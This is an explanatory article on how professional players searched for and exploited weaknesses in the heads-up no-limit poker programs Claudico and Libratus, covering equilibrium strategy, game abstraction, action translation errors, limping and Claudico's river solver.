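# How professional poker players searched for weaknesses in the heads-up no-limit programs Claudico and Libratus

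## Heads-up no-limit hold'em and what counts as a leak

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker in which a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. For several years it was the main benchmark for computer play in games with hidden information. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University twice matched one of their programs against a team of four professionals who specialised in the game. In spring 2015 the professionals beat Claudico over 80,000 hands, and in January 2017 its successor, Libratus, beat its opponents over 120,000 hands. Both teams of professionals looked for leaks, which are mistakes that a program makes repeatedly and that an opponent who knows about them can exploit.

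### The game and its units

Each hand starts with two forced bets, the blinds. In both matches the small blind was 50 chips and the big blind 100. The dealer posts the small blind, and the players switch roles after every hand. Each player gets two private cards, and then the first round of betting, called preflop, begins. Then three shared cards are dealt face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with another round of betting each time. If nobody has folded by the end, the player with the better five-card hand wins the pot. The dealer acts first preflop and last in every later round.

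A player facing a bet can fold, call or raise; a player not facing one can check or bet. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives the rules for bet sizes. A bet must be a whole number of chips and at least one big blind, and a raise must be at least as large as the bet before it, except that a player may always go all-in. Sam Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, notes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015) that the dealer's first raise can therefore be to any number from 200 to 20,000. A full stack is 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Stacks return to that size after every hand and only the running score carries over, so a program needs a strategy for only one stack size.

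Before the flop, a player limps by calling the big blind instead of raising. "Claudico" is Latin for "I limp". A player opens by making the first raise, and three-bets by reraising an open. The reraise is called a three-bet because the big blind counts as the first bet and the open as the second.

Researchers usually give results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand (mbb/hand), while professionals prefer big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). One bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind as dealer and a full big blind in the other seat, an average of 750 mbb/hand. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson's 2016 doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, gives a rule of thumb that a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/hand, which is 5 bb/100, or five chips a hand at these stakes.

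### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy gives a probability for each action at every decision a player could face. A best response to a fixed strategy is one that wins the most against it. Two strategies form an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss and the players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, even to an opponent who knows it completely. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its best response than an equilibrium strategy loses to its own.

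Suppose a player bluffs with a worthless hand, betting the size of the pot. A fold wins the bluffer one pot, and a call costs the same amount. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff earns f − (1 − f), or 2f − 1, pots on average. It breaks even if the opponent folds half the time and earns an average of 0.2 pots if the opponent folds 60% of the time. For a bet of b pots, the break-even folding rate is b/(1 + b), which is one time in three against a half-pot bet and ten times in eleven against a bet of ten pots. So a player can defend correctly against the usual bet sizes and still fold far too often, or too rarely, against an unusual one.

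An equilibrium player may gain nothing from an opponent who folds 60% of the time, even though folding that often looks like a mistake. A simplified game shows why. Ganzfried describes it, following Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen's book *The Mathematics of Poker*, and the version here has a single bet size. Player A is equally likely to hold a sure winner or a sure loser and knows which, but player B does not. The pot is 1, and A may check or bet 1. In equilibrium, A bets every winner and half of the losers, which makes calling and folding equally good for B. B folds half the time, which makes bluffing and checking equally good for A with a loser. A's average winnings, in pots per hand, are as follows.

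| A's strategy | B folds 50% | B folds 60% | B never folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet every winner and half the losers (equilibrium) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bet every winner and every loser | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When B folds too much, A's equilibrium strategy earns more from bluffs but gets called less often with winning hands, and the two effects cancel exactly. To gain the extra 0.05 pots, which is B's exploitability in this game, A has to bluff with every losing hand. That is risky because if B notices and stops folding, A earns only 0.50 pots, compared with 0.75 from equilibrium play.

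This is why Johanson calls equilibrium a "defensive" strategy. It wins something from blunders, such as putting money in with a hand that should always fold, but it is not designed to find mistakes. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, give the same reason for building Libratus this way, which is that a program that tries to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable itself. The professionals did not have this constraint, because a human who bluffs too much against a program with a fixed strategy runs little risk when the program will not adjust.

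### Existing, found, profitable

Accounts of these matches often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Whether a leak exists is a fact about the strategy, and a computer can sometimes establish it without playing a hand. In 2011, Johanson and his colleagues worked out how to compute a full best response in limit hold'em, the simpler variant with fixed bet sizes, and applied the method to programs from the previous year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. Three of the programs had come within 7 mbb/hand of a fourth in head-to-head play, but the exploitability of the four ranged from 135 to 300 mbb/hand. Their match results had barely reflected this difference. The full calculation was infeasible for no-limit hold'em, so researchers relied on lower bounds from simple computed opponents such as local best response.

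Identifying a leak is also hard, because a player sees only actions and a good strategy randomises. Twelve folds to 20 pot-sized bets would fit the player above who folds 60% of the time, but a player who folds exactly half the time would fold at least that often in about a quarter of such samples. And an odd-looking play isn't necessarily a mistake. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) examines a near-perfect strategy for the limit game. The strategy follows human convention in almost never limping, but when it is not the dealer it plays more hands than most humans do.

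The last claim is that somebody can profit from the leak at the table. The situation has to come up often enough to matter, and reaching it must not cost more than the mistake is worth. A leak that is worth two pots but comes up once in 50,000 hands is real but nearly useless to a person. The least exploitable of the 2010 programs was exploitable for 135 mbb/hand, more than two and a half times a professional's target win rate, but Johanson and his colleagues thought an adversary who did not know its complete strategy beforehand was unlikely to win that much.

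### Why every program had leaks

No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, a figure Brown and Sandholm take from Johanson's 2013 count. A decision point is what a player can see when it is their turn to act: two private cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. Johanson could not count these by going through the whole game, so he used the fact that a player's legal actions depend only on the chips left, the size of the bet to call and whether checking is allowed. His algorithm counts the betting sequences that lead to each combination of these, one round at a time, and then multiplies by the number of ways the cards can be dealt.

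The limit game, by comparison, has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, and Bowling and colleagues essentially solved it in January 2015 using about 900 core-years of computation. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of just under 1 mbb/hand, too little to detect reliably in a human lifetime of play. No-limit was too large to solve this way. Johanson calculated that writing down a strategy at one byte per action would take 5 × 10^135 yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

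So programs solved an abstraction, a smaller game meant to resemble the real one, and played its solution. Ganzfried describes approximating a game of 10^165 states with one of 10^14. The full game has more states than decision points because states also take into account the cards a player cannot see.

Programs shrink the game in two ways. Card abstraction groups similar hands so that the program plays them identically. Brown and Sandholm's example is a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, which are nearly the same hand, though at the highest level the difference can decide who wins. For the strategy Libratus computed before its match, their algorithm sorted 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million groups, and 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Action abstraction keeps only some bet sizes, because there is little reason to study a bet of $101 separately from one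 of $100.

Each shortcut can cause leaks. If the best play differs between two hands in the same group, the program must misplay at least one of them. A human can also bet an amount that the abstraction lacks. The program then has to treat the bet as some nearby size, which is called action translation. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) showed in *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets* that taking the closest size can produce a very exploitable player.

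Solving the small game more thoroughly did not reliably help either. Johanson and his colleagues tracked two limit hold'em strategies during the computation. The strategies' exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then rose slowly, even as they kept improving within their abstractions. Larger abstractions lowered exploitability fairly steadily in the team's tests, but examples from toy games show that this is not guaranteed.

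### Polaris, 2007 and 2008

Before 2015, the best evidence on how professionals fared against this kind of program came from the limit game. In July 2007, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played four sessions in Vancouver against Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta. They played duplicate poker, in which each man faced a separate copy of the program and the same cards were dealt at both tables with the sides swapped, so that good cards helped both sides. The humans won two sessions, lost one and drew one. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* gives their total profit as $395 over 3,990 hands with a $10 big blind, or roughly 10 mbb/hand, and the university found no statistically significant difference in skill. Johanson later reanalysed the hands with a method that removes much more of the luck, and concluded that Polaris had been the favourite.

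A year later, an improved Polaris played seven professionals from the coaching site Stoxpoker, winning three matches, losing two and tying one. Harris (2008), in *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*, reports that the program now switched between strategies according to how its opponent played, a change meant to counter the search for leaks. This made it harder for the professionals to adjust during a session or compare notes afterwards. The raw scores were again not statistically significant, though Johanson's reanalysis supports the victory.

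Polaris had large weaknesses for the professionals to find. Bowling and colleagues put the exploitability of the 2007 version at 276 mbb/hand and of the 2008 version at 235, though both versions used several strategies, so these numbers are only a guide to what the players faced. Johanson calls Polaris "shockingly exploitable by human standards". Cepheus, which plays close to equilibrium and does not target an opponent's mistakes, wins 26 and 22 mbb/hand from the same two programs, less than a tenth of what a best response would win. The professionals won less than that in 2007 and lost in 2008. Nobody could calculate how much they were missing until 2011. They also had little time to search, because their sessions lasted only 500 hands, while each of Claudico's opponents would play 20,000.

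No program had yet played no-limit against players this strong. Claudico's developers had tested it only against other programs, most of which also played fixed approximations of equilibrium and did not probe for weaknesses. Ganzfried writes that the developers "really had no idea what to expect".

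## The 2015 match: how four professionals searched Claudico for weaknesses

Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les each played 20,000 hands against Claudico at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 24 April to 8 May 2015. All four ranked among the world's ten best players of heads-up no-limit hold'em, and several professionals had published rankings with Polk at the top. In the university's announcement, *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Walters and Watts, 2015), Sandholm gave Claudico a 50% chance of winning. Polk thought the humans had an edge, but he did not know what to expect from the program. According to *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the players had a chance beforehand to watch Tartanian7, an earlier version of Claudico that won the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

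### Mirrored cards and a fixed prize pool

The players played duplicate poker in pairs, as Laak and Eslami had against Polaris. Polk's partner was Les, and Kim's was Li. The organisers put one member of each pair in a different room of the casino so that partners couldn't compare cards during play. The players worked from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. on 13 days, with one day off, and each played roughly 1,500 hands a day.

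The casino and Microsoft Research put up $100,000. Each player received $10,000, and the four divided the other $60,000 in proportion to how many chips each finished ahead of Les, who placed lowest among them. Li finished 609,515 chips ahead of Les, which was 58% of the players' combined leads over Les, so he received 58% of the $60,000. The payouts in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Man bests machine in two-week poker tourney at Rivers Casino* match this formula.

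| Player | Result in chips | bb/100 | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | +529,033 | +26.5 | $44,676 |
| Doug Polk | +213,671 | +10.7 | $26,734 |
| Dong Kim | +70,491 | +3.5 | $18,589 |
| Jason Les | −80,482 | −4.0 | $10,000 |

Ganzfried describes the scheme as a way to give each human a financial reason to try his best. But it was an odd incentive for a team searching for leaks, because the four would have shared the same $100,000 even if they had all lost, and a player who told the others about a leak he had found could expect a smaller share. Les nevertheless describes the search as joint work.

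The individual results are weak evidence of who played best, because only a pair's combined score corrects for the cards. Li and Kim together won 599,524 chips, or 15.0 bb/100, while Polk and Les won 133,189, or 3.3 bb/100. After the first week, Polk was 400,368 chips ahead and Les was 228,066 behind. Polk then lost nearly half of his lead. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) attributes this to a change in Claudico's strategy. But while Polk was losing about 187,000 chips, Les was winning about 148,000 with the opposite cards, so most of that swing was probably luck evening out.

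### A tie or a win?

The humans' combined lead was 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The university announced a "statistical tie" because the lead was not quite large enough to be statistically significant. Ganzfried, who had helped build Claudico, called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% confidence level but not at 95%.

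They were describing the same number. If the two sides had been equally strong, luck would have produced a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time. Researchers usually require 95% confidence, so the university was right that the lead fell short, but that isn't enough evidence to call the match a tie. The 95% interval around 9.16 only just includes zero, so it must extend about as far in the other direction, to somewhere between 18 and 20 bb/100. The result was therefore compatible with anything from no human advantage to a very large one, and the best single estimate was still 9.16.

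Sandholm also argued that the lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in chips that the two sides bet. That percentage has no bearing on statistical significance, which depends on how much results vary from hand to hand. It also sets a standard that almost nobody could meet. The two sides bet an average of about 2,100 chips per hand, and the win rate that Johanson gives as a professional's target, five chips per hand, is about a quarter of 1% of that.

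Polk spoke after Sandholm at the closing news conference and disagreed with him. He called the match fairly close but said that the humans had the edge. He told the Los Angeles Times that winning nine of the 13 days was a pretty good ratio, though a fair coin would come up heads at least nine times in 13 about 13% of the time. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser counted ten winning days, which would happen about 5% of the time. Les was closer to the university's position and accepted that the result was technically not a complete victory.

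The margin was unremarkable by the standards of matches between top professionals. Ganzfried notes that Kim had recently beaten Nick Frame by 13.87 bb/100 over 15,000 hands, and that Polk had earlier beaten Ben Sulsky by 24.67 bb/100, also over 15,000 hands. Those matches were shorter, so luck may have affected their results more.

### What the players did between and during sessions

The professionals found it hard to read Claudico the way they read each other. It bet anything from a tenth of the pot to many times the pot. *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015) reports Sandholm's explanation that the program used each size with a balanced mix of good and bad hands, so the size alone did not reveal much. Claudico also sometimes checked the best possible hand until the river and then went all-in. Les said this meant he could never rule out a strong hand in situations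 where a human would not have one.

The players started by recording Claudico's unusual plays. Polk said in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* (Walters and Watts, 2015) that he took notes whenever Claudico made a move he didn't expect. A Los Angeles Times reporter watched him do this late in the match, when Claudico checked and called a bet, then checked and raised. Polk complained to Kim across the room, folded and took note. In another hand, the program risked all its chips with a ten and a five of different suits.

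On many nights the players stayed up for several hours after the 10 p.m. finish, searching the day's hands for patterns and weaknesses. This was close to their routine for online play, where they used analysis software and kept logs of their opponents' tendencies. The mirrored cards may have helped, because Claudico's cards against Polk were the ones Les held in the other room. Partners who compared hands after a session could in principle work out what Claudico had held even when it folded.

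*Jason Les* (Pempus, 2015), an interview in the magazine Card Player, gives the fullest account of how all this changed the professionals' play. Because Claudico did not adjust to its opponents, "our style got really crazy," Les said. The players used strange bet sizes wherever they found that these confused the program's action translation.

They also used blockers, which are cards in a player's own hand that make certain hands impossible or unlikely for the opponent. Suppose three of the shared cards are spades and Claudico makes a huge bet, as it would with the best possible flush. A player who holds the ace of spades knows that Claudico can't have that flush and can call with a weaker hand than usual. Les said that catching bluffs this way was "the big deal" and decided some very large pots. He could also bluff when he held a blocker, and Claudico would sometimes fold a good hand.

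In early 2017 he described the general method more bluntly to Business Insider, in *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*. The goal was to find any area where the program might be weak and exploit it as much as possible, however ridiculous the strategy looked.

Les was only partly right that Claudico's strategy stayed fixed. Claudico did not track its opponents, but a supercomputer kept refining its strategy throughout the match, and Sandholm's team tried different versions of its software modules. The developers also removed its largest river bets partway through. A weakness that the players found in the first week could therefore have disappeared by the second.

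Sandholm thought the program played much better in the second half, and the score is consistent with that. The humans led by 680,450 chips after 61,000 hands, according to Card Player's *Poker Pros Extend Lead In Match Against Claudico*, so they won only about 2.8 bb/100 over the last 19,000. It is less clear when the slowdown began. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) gives a lead of 626,892 after 42,100 hands, which would mean the humans had been winning slowly since halfway. Card Player's *Poker Pros Dominating In Human Vs. Machine Match* gives 458,902 at the end of the seventh day, which should be about the same point. If that figure is right, they kept winning at nearly 12 bb/100 until the last quarter. Neither the last quarter nor the whole second half was long enough to show whether the program had improved or the humans had been less lucky.

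Spectators, who could watch the organisers' online stream, also looked for weaknesses. By September 2015, a thread about the match on the poker forum Two Plus Two had reached 1,609 posts and more than 230,000 views. Posters singled out three hands that Ganzfried later discussed as examples of Claudico's weaknesses. In two of them, the program folded after putting in about half or more of its stack, and in the third it made an enormous bluff with a poorly chosen hand. After the match, Ganzfried and Polk went through the log files for the two folds together and found that Claudico had been using the wrong pot size. Polk had alluded to this kind of error in an interview with the site HighStakesDB, and Ganzfried had the impression that Polk considered it Claudico's biggest weakness.

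People on a forum can easily spot this sort of mistake, because a terrible fold is obvious to anyone watching, but they are much less likely to notice that a program does something reasonable slightly too often. The players had the data to find such tendencies, but they had a reason to keep quiet. When Sandholm invited them to dinner after the match, Li joked that the developers wanted to learn how to improve the bot, and said the players couldn't share much because they might be coming back. Sandholm declined to reveal what the players had learned about their own game. As a result, the evidence on Claudico's subtler leaks consists mostly of brief remarks, some made almost two years later.

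### Did limping cost Claudico chips?

The players noticed Claudico's limping right away. Most professionals considered it a beginner's habit, and Ganzfried quotes the line "Limping is for Losers" from a strategy book by Phil Gordon. But Sandholm told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that limping was advantageous for the program (*Who's got the upper hand?*, 2015).

The early evidence supported Sandholm's view. Ganzfried writes that Claudico limped with close to 10% of its hands and, based on his discussions with players who had analysed the results, seems to have profited from those hands overall. *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* also reported, from a preliminary look at the results, that the humans had not seriously exploited the limps.

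In 2017, people from both sides instead described Claudico's limping as a weakness. Les told Business Insider that Claudico had limped with too many bad hands, which gave away when it was weak. Brown told Pempus, in *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*, that raising Claudico's limps was "pretty effective" and accounted for a big part of the humans' margin.

All of these claims can be true because they are about different things. Ganzfried's claim is about whether Claudico won or lost chips overall when it limped, Les's is about which hands it should have limped with, and Brown's is about how much the humans gained from its mistakes.

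The betting after a limp shows how a profitable play can also be a costly leak. The pot holds 200 chips, 100 from each player. If the human in the big blind raises to 400, they risk 300 more chips to win those 200, so the raise pays for itself immediately if Claudico folds at least 60% of the time, almost regardless of the human's cards. If Claudico limps with enough strong hands, it can punish these raises, but if most of its limps are weak, it has to keep folding.

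Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 limps are with good hands, which win 200 chips each on average. The other 60 are with bad hands, and Claudico folds them to a raise and loses 100 chips each time. It wins 8,000 chips and loses 6,000, so its limps are profitable overall, as Ganzfried reported, and earn an average of 20 chips each in this example. But if it had folded the bad hands straight away, it would have lost only its small blind of 50 chips on each. Limping with them gave the humans an extra 3,000 chips, or 30 for each of the 100 limps.

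If Ganzfried's 10% refers to all 80,000 hands, Claudico limped about 8,000 times and would have wasted 240,000 chips over the match, a third of the humans' winning margin. If it refers only to the hands in which Claudico was the dealer and could limp, the waste would be half that. The actual loss could be higher, because some of the good hands might have won more with a raise, or lower, because the public accounts don't establish the figure of 60 bad hands or how often the humans raised.

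The players may also have changed their approach partway through. If they let Claudico limp without a raise at first and raised more often after studying the hands, the match total could look fine for Claudico even though its limps were losing chips by the end.

Claudico probably had a limping leak. Les and Brown, who were on opposite sides, both identified it, and neither was committed to the view that limping is always wrong. The size of the leak is much less certain. Brown gave no figure, and the claim that limping made up a "big chunk" of the margin is hard to reconcile with the preliminary report of June 2015 unless the later analysis found something new. Comparing what each type of limped hand won with what it would have won by folding or raising would settle the question. That was difficult at the time because Claudico's strategy took up about two terabytes, which Spice and Watts describe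 as far more than the team could analyse.

### Exploitation or better poker?

Before the 2017 match, the developers tested Libratus against Claudico, and Libratus won by 10 to 12 bb/100. The humans had beaten Claudico by about 9 bb/100 in 2015, so the developers expected Libratus to have a small edge over human players, but it won the 2017 match by more than 14 bb/100.

Brown concluded that the developers had underestimated how much of the humans' edge in 2015 came from exploitation. Libratus had beaten Claudico without trying to exploit it, so its 10 to 12 bb/100 reflected how well it played in general. The humans' 9 bb/100 against Claudico included whatever they had gained by finding its weaknesses, and those gains would not carry over to an opponent without the same weaknesses. On this view, the 2015 result overstated how well the professionals played in general.

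The arithmetic is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The 2015 margin was so uncertain that the humans' true edge over Claudico could have been close to zero. If it was, we would expect a program that beat Claudico by 10 to 12 to beat the humans by about as much, which would leave little exploitation to explain. Two poker results also don't reliably predict a third, because one strategy can do unusually well against another for reasons unrelated to overall strength.

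The timing of the humans' winnings isn't clear evidence either. If they had needed to discover weaknesses before profiting from them, their lead should have grown faster as the match went on, but it grew more slowly. However, they had watched Tartanian7 beforehand and spotted the limping immediately, so they may have been exploiting some weaknesses from the first day, and the developers were changing the program during the match. Better support for Brown's view comes from the specific tactics he and Les named, such as raising limps, calling with blockers and betting in sizes that Claudico misread, each of which worked because of a known limitation in the program.

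## Why unusual bet sizes made Claudico misjudge the pot

Claudico's precomputed strategy had responses to only a short list of bet sizes, which its developers chose by hand. The list varied with the situation and ran from a tenth of the pot to all-in. Les described it to Pempus as going up in steps of about a quarter of the pot. When a human bet an amount between two sizes on the list, Claudico chose one of the two, looked up its response to that bet, and played the rest of the hand as if the human had made it. Most of the harm came after that first response, because Claudico used the wrong pot size in its later decisions.

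### Choosing between two sizes

The simplest rule is to treat a bet as the closest size the program knows. Several early no-limit programs measured closeness by ratio, which puts the boundary between two sizes at the square root of their product. Suppose a program knows only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet, the pot is 500, and each player has 20,000 chips left. The boundary is then about 3,160 chips, so the program responds to a bet of 3,000 as if it were a bet of 500. An opponent can bet 3,000 with strong hands and much less with weak ones, and the program will respond to both the same way.

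Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron pointed out in *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets* that an opponent can do this without knowing the program's strategy. The opponent only needs to know which bets the program treats alike, and the researchers had a method for working that out within 100 hands. One of their test opponents never looked at its cards. It made the largest flop bet that the program would treat as pot-sized, then the smallest turn bet that the program would treat as all-in. By then the program's figure for the pot was far too small, so it folded too often, and the test opponent won $27 a hand with a $2 big blind.

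To remedy this, they chose at random between the two neighbouring sizes, with the nearer one more likely. The opponent that ignored its cards then lost more than $5 a hand. Another test opponent did look at its cards. It bet the largest amount that the program would treat as a given size when its hand was in the best quarter, and the smallest such amount otherwise. The random rule cut its winnings from $5.42 a hand to $1.50.

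Claudico used a later randomised rule, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, introduced in 2013. Let x be the human's bet as a fraction of the pot, and let A and B be the nearest sizes below and above it in the abstraction, also as fractions of the pot. The program reads the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

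and otherwise reads it as B. Ganzfried gives the example of a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, where the nearest sizes are a check, which counts as a bet of zero, and a quarter of the pot. So x is 0.2, A is 0 and B is 0.25, and the formula gives (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2), or 1/6. Claudico would treat this bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet the other five times.

The formula follows from the break-even folding rate for a bluff, x/(1 + x), which is 16.7% for a bet of a fifth of the pot and 20% for a quarter. If the program treats a bet of a fifth of the pot as a quarter-pot bet five times in six and as a check otherwise, it folds 5/6 × 20% of the time, or 16.7%, because it never folds to a check. The mapping gives the exact break-even folding rate for every x between A and B, at least in a simplified game where the hand ends after a call.

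Ganzfried and Sandholm found that the earlier rules were highly exploitable and that their own was much less so. It also performed well against the programs entered in the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Claudico used this rule but still misjudged the pot when a hand continued after the call.

### How the error grows during a hand

*Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives an example. The pot is 5,000, both players have 17,500 chips left, and the abstraction contains bets of 5,000 and 17,500. The human bets 10,000. Under the pseudo-harmonic mapping, a program would treat this as a bet of 5,000 with probability 0.4. If it does so and calls, the real pot is 25,000 and each player has 7,500 left, but the program will look up a strategy for a pot of 15,000 with 12,500 left.

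Those situations call for different play. Suppose the program considers an all-in bluff on the next card. In the game its strategy was built for, the human would have to pay 12,500 to call, for a final pot of 40,000, and would need to win 31% of the time to justify it. In the real game, the human pays only 7,500 and needs to win 19% of the time. The human should therefore call much more often, and the program should bluff less often.

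Later bets widen the gap between the real and assumed pots because the program's strategy gives its bets as fractions of the pot. If the real pot is 1,500 chips but the strategy is based on a pot of 1,000, two more bets of two-thirds of the pot, each called, bring the real pot to about 8,170 and the assumed one to about 5,440. The error grows from 500 chips to more than 2,700. Because the players start the hand with fixed stacks, the program is also increasingly wrong about how many chips are left to bet.

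### Two folds that looked right to the program

Both of the folds that Ganzfried and Polk traced in the log files happened this way. In one, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit against the human's pair of nines, and folded before the flop after putting in nearly 10,000 chips. It had treated the human's raise as a smaller one, so the strategy it looked up was for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000. If calling meant committing the rest of its 20,000 chips, the two versions of the decision compare as follows.

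| | Assumed by the strategy | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in | about 7,000 | about 10,000 |
| Cost of calling | 13,000 | 10,000 |
| Final pot | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance of winning needed to call | 32.5% | 25% |

Claudico's hand, an ace and a four, would beat a pair of nines about 33% of the time. Against nines, calling was worth about 3,200 chips more than folding with the real numbers, but only about 200 more with the assumed numbers. The human's cards were hidden, however, and might have been a pair of aces, against which Claudico's hand does much worse. If the human's range was even slightly stronger than nines, folding was correct under the assumed numbers. The wrong pot size changes the correct decision here only for hands that win between 25% and 32.5% of the time.

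In the other hand, Claudico held the king of diamonds and a ten, and folded to an all-in bet on the turn after putting about three-quarters of its stack in the pot. It had the highest pair available, and because three of the shared cards were diamonds, it also had a chance at a flush. The human held the ace of diamonds and a two, and so was behind at the time but drawing to a better flush.

The mistake began on the flop, when the human raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's abstraction. The next option down was a call, and Claudico treated the raise as one. Ganzfried puts the chance of this at around 3%. Under the formula, if the smallest raise in the abstraction were half the pot and the human raised by 0.48 of the pot, the program would treat the raise as a call 2.7% of the time. Claudico still had to put in the chips to match the real raise, but its strategy on the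 turn did not account for them.

This fold gave up far more chips on average than the first. Claudico had about 5,000 chips left and could have called for a chance at a pot of 40,000, so it needed to win only one time in eight. Against the human's actual cards, it would have lost if the last card was one of the eight remaining diamonds or three remaining aces, 11 of the 44 unseen cards. Leaving aside straights, it would have won about three times in four, so calling was worth roughly 25,000 chips more than folding. Around 30 mistakes of that size would add up to the humans' entire winning margin.

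Polk agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size the strategy assumed. The logs therefore show a weakness that computing the strategy more accurately in advance would not have fixed.

### Rare errors and opponents who look for them

A misreading that occurred 3% of the time would cost Claudico little against opponents who triggered it by accident, as the programs in its earlier tests would have done. But the professionals could make the same awkward raise whenever the situation came up, and in 100 attempts they could expect about three misreadings. Most of these would not make Claudico fold and lose three-quarters of a stack, but each attempt cost the professionals little, since a raise of 0.48 of the pot is hardly worse than a raise of half the pot.

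An opponent can also choose what kind of error to cause. The program rarely misreads a raise just under the smallest size on its list, but when it does, it misses the entire raise. A bet in the middle of a wide gap between listed sizes causes a smaller error nearly every time. Randomising protects the program because the human can't tell how it has read a bet on a given hand. This protection is much weaker over a long match, because the human can keep using the sizes that make money on average.

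Ganzfried also says that these errors add up against opponents who know about them, and he understood Polk to consider this Claudico's worst flaw. But he gives no count of how often it happened, and two folds that spectators picked out because they looked terrible are not a fair sample. Although the mechanism is well established, it is unclear how much of the humans' winnings came from it.

### Why a better rounding rule would not have fixed this

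Ganzfried calls this the off-tree problem because the human's bet takes the hand off the tree of betting sequences that the program has solved. Any rounding rule has to choose a size that is on the tree. If the real pot is 25,000 and the program has strategies only for pots of 15,000 and 40,000, either choice misstates the pot, and choosing at random only varies whether the estimate is too low or too high.

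*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives the example of a bet of 12,000 when the closest sizes in the abstraction are 10,000 and 15,000. The program cannot work out its actual pot odds for a call. Schmid, who helped build the poker program DeepStack, describes randomised translation as "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound". This is harsh on a rule that turned a loss of $27 a hand into a profit in the 2009 tests, but he is right that it does not fix the underlying problem.

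Adding more bet sizes narrows the gaps between them but requires much more computation. Doubling the number of sizes available at each of four successive bets multiplies the number of betting sequences by 16, and the developers had already spent several months computing Claudico's strategy on 961 processor cores. Choosing which sizes to add is also hard. In 2013, Ganzfried and Sandholm found cases where a program did better when its abstraction included a poor bet size and left out the best one.

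Some programs from the University of Alberta instead tried to return to the tree. If the real pot was larger or smaller than the assumed one, the program would bet an amount that made the two match again. Ganzfried objects that the program then has to make a bet it would otherwise avoid, which is itself a mistake.

### What the river solver corrected

Claudico had a remedy for this problem on the river, the last round of betting. There, it set aside its precomputed strategy and solved the rest of the hand during play.

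It first worked out both players' ranges. For each pair of private cards, it looked up how likely a player following the precomputed strategy was to have bet the hand this way, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the player was to hold those cards. Next, it calculated each hand's equity against the other player's range, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie, and grouped hands with similar equity. Finally, it computed an exact equilibrium for this reduced game, using a list of bet sizes prepared for the actual pot and stacks. In one example from Ganzfried and Sandholm, the whole process took seven seconds. The players noticed the delay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), they weren't used to waiting so long for an opponent to act on the final card.

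Because the solver used the real pot size, an earlier misreading no longer distorted how large a bet or call was relative to the pot. In the example above with the 10,000 bet, the program would start the river with the correct pot of 25,000. In tests with a predecessor of Claudico, counting only hands that reached the river, adding the solver gained 87 mbb/hand against Hyperborean and 29 against Slumbot, the two strongest programs of the 2013 competition. Both gains were statistically significant, though the margins of error were wide (50 and 25). Polk thought the river was the strongest part of Claudico's game, and Les also found it hard to play against on the river.

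But the solver started too late to affect the two folds in the logs, which happened before the flop and on the turn. Even on the river, it did not remove every effect of an unusual bet. The precomputed strategy has no probabilities for a bet outside the abstraction, so the solver's ranges had to come from the translated version of the hand. Brown told Pempus in 2017 that Claudico's solver, unlike Libratus's, did not recompute after each human bet. An unusual bet on the river could therefore still fall between the sizes that the solver had prepared for.

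The ranges also assumed that the human had played the earlier rounds as Claudico's own strategy would have. In Ganzfried and Sandholm's example, the program held a ten and an eight that the board had not improved. Nearly 300 of the opponent's 1,081 possible hands were weaker, yet the solver gave Claudico's hand an equity of zero, because under the precomputed strategy the opponent would never have reached the river this way with any of those weaker hands. The professionals were deliberately playing strangely, so estimates like this could be badly wrong.

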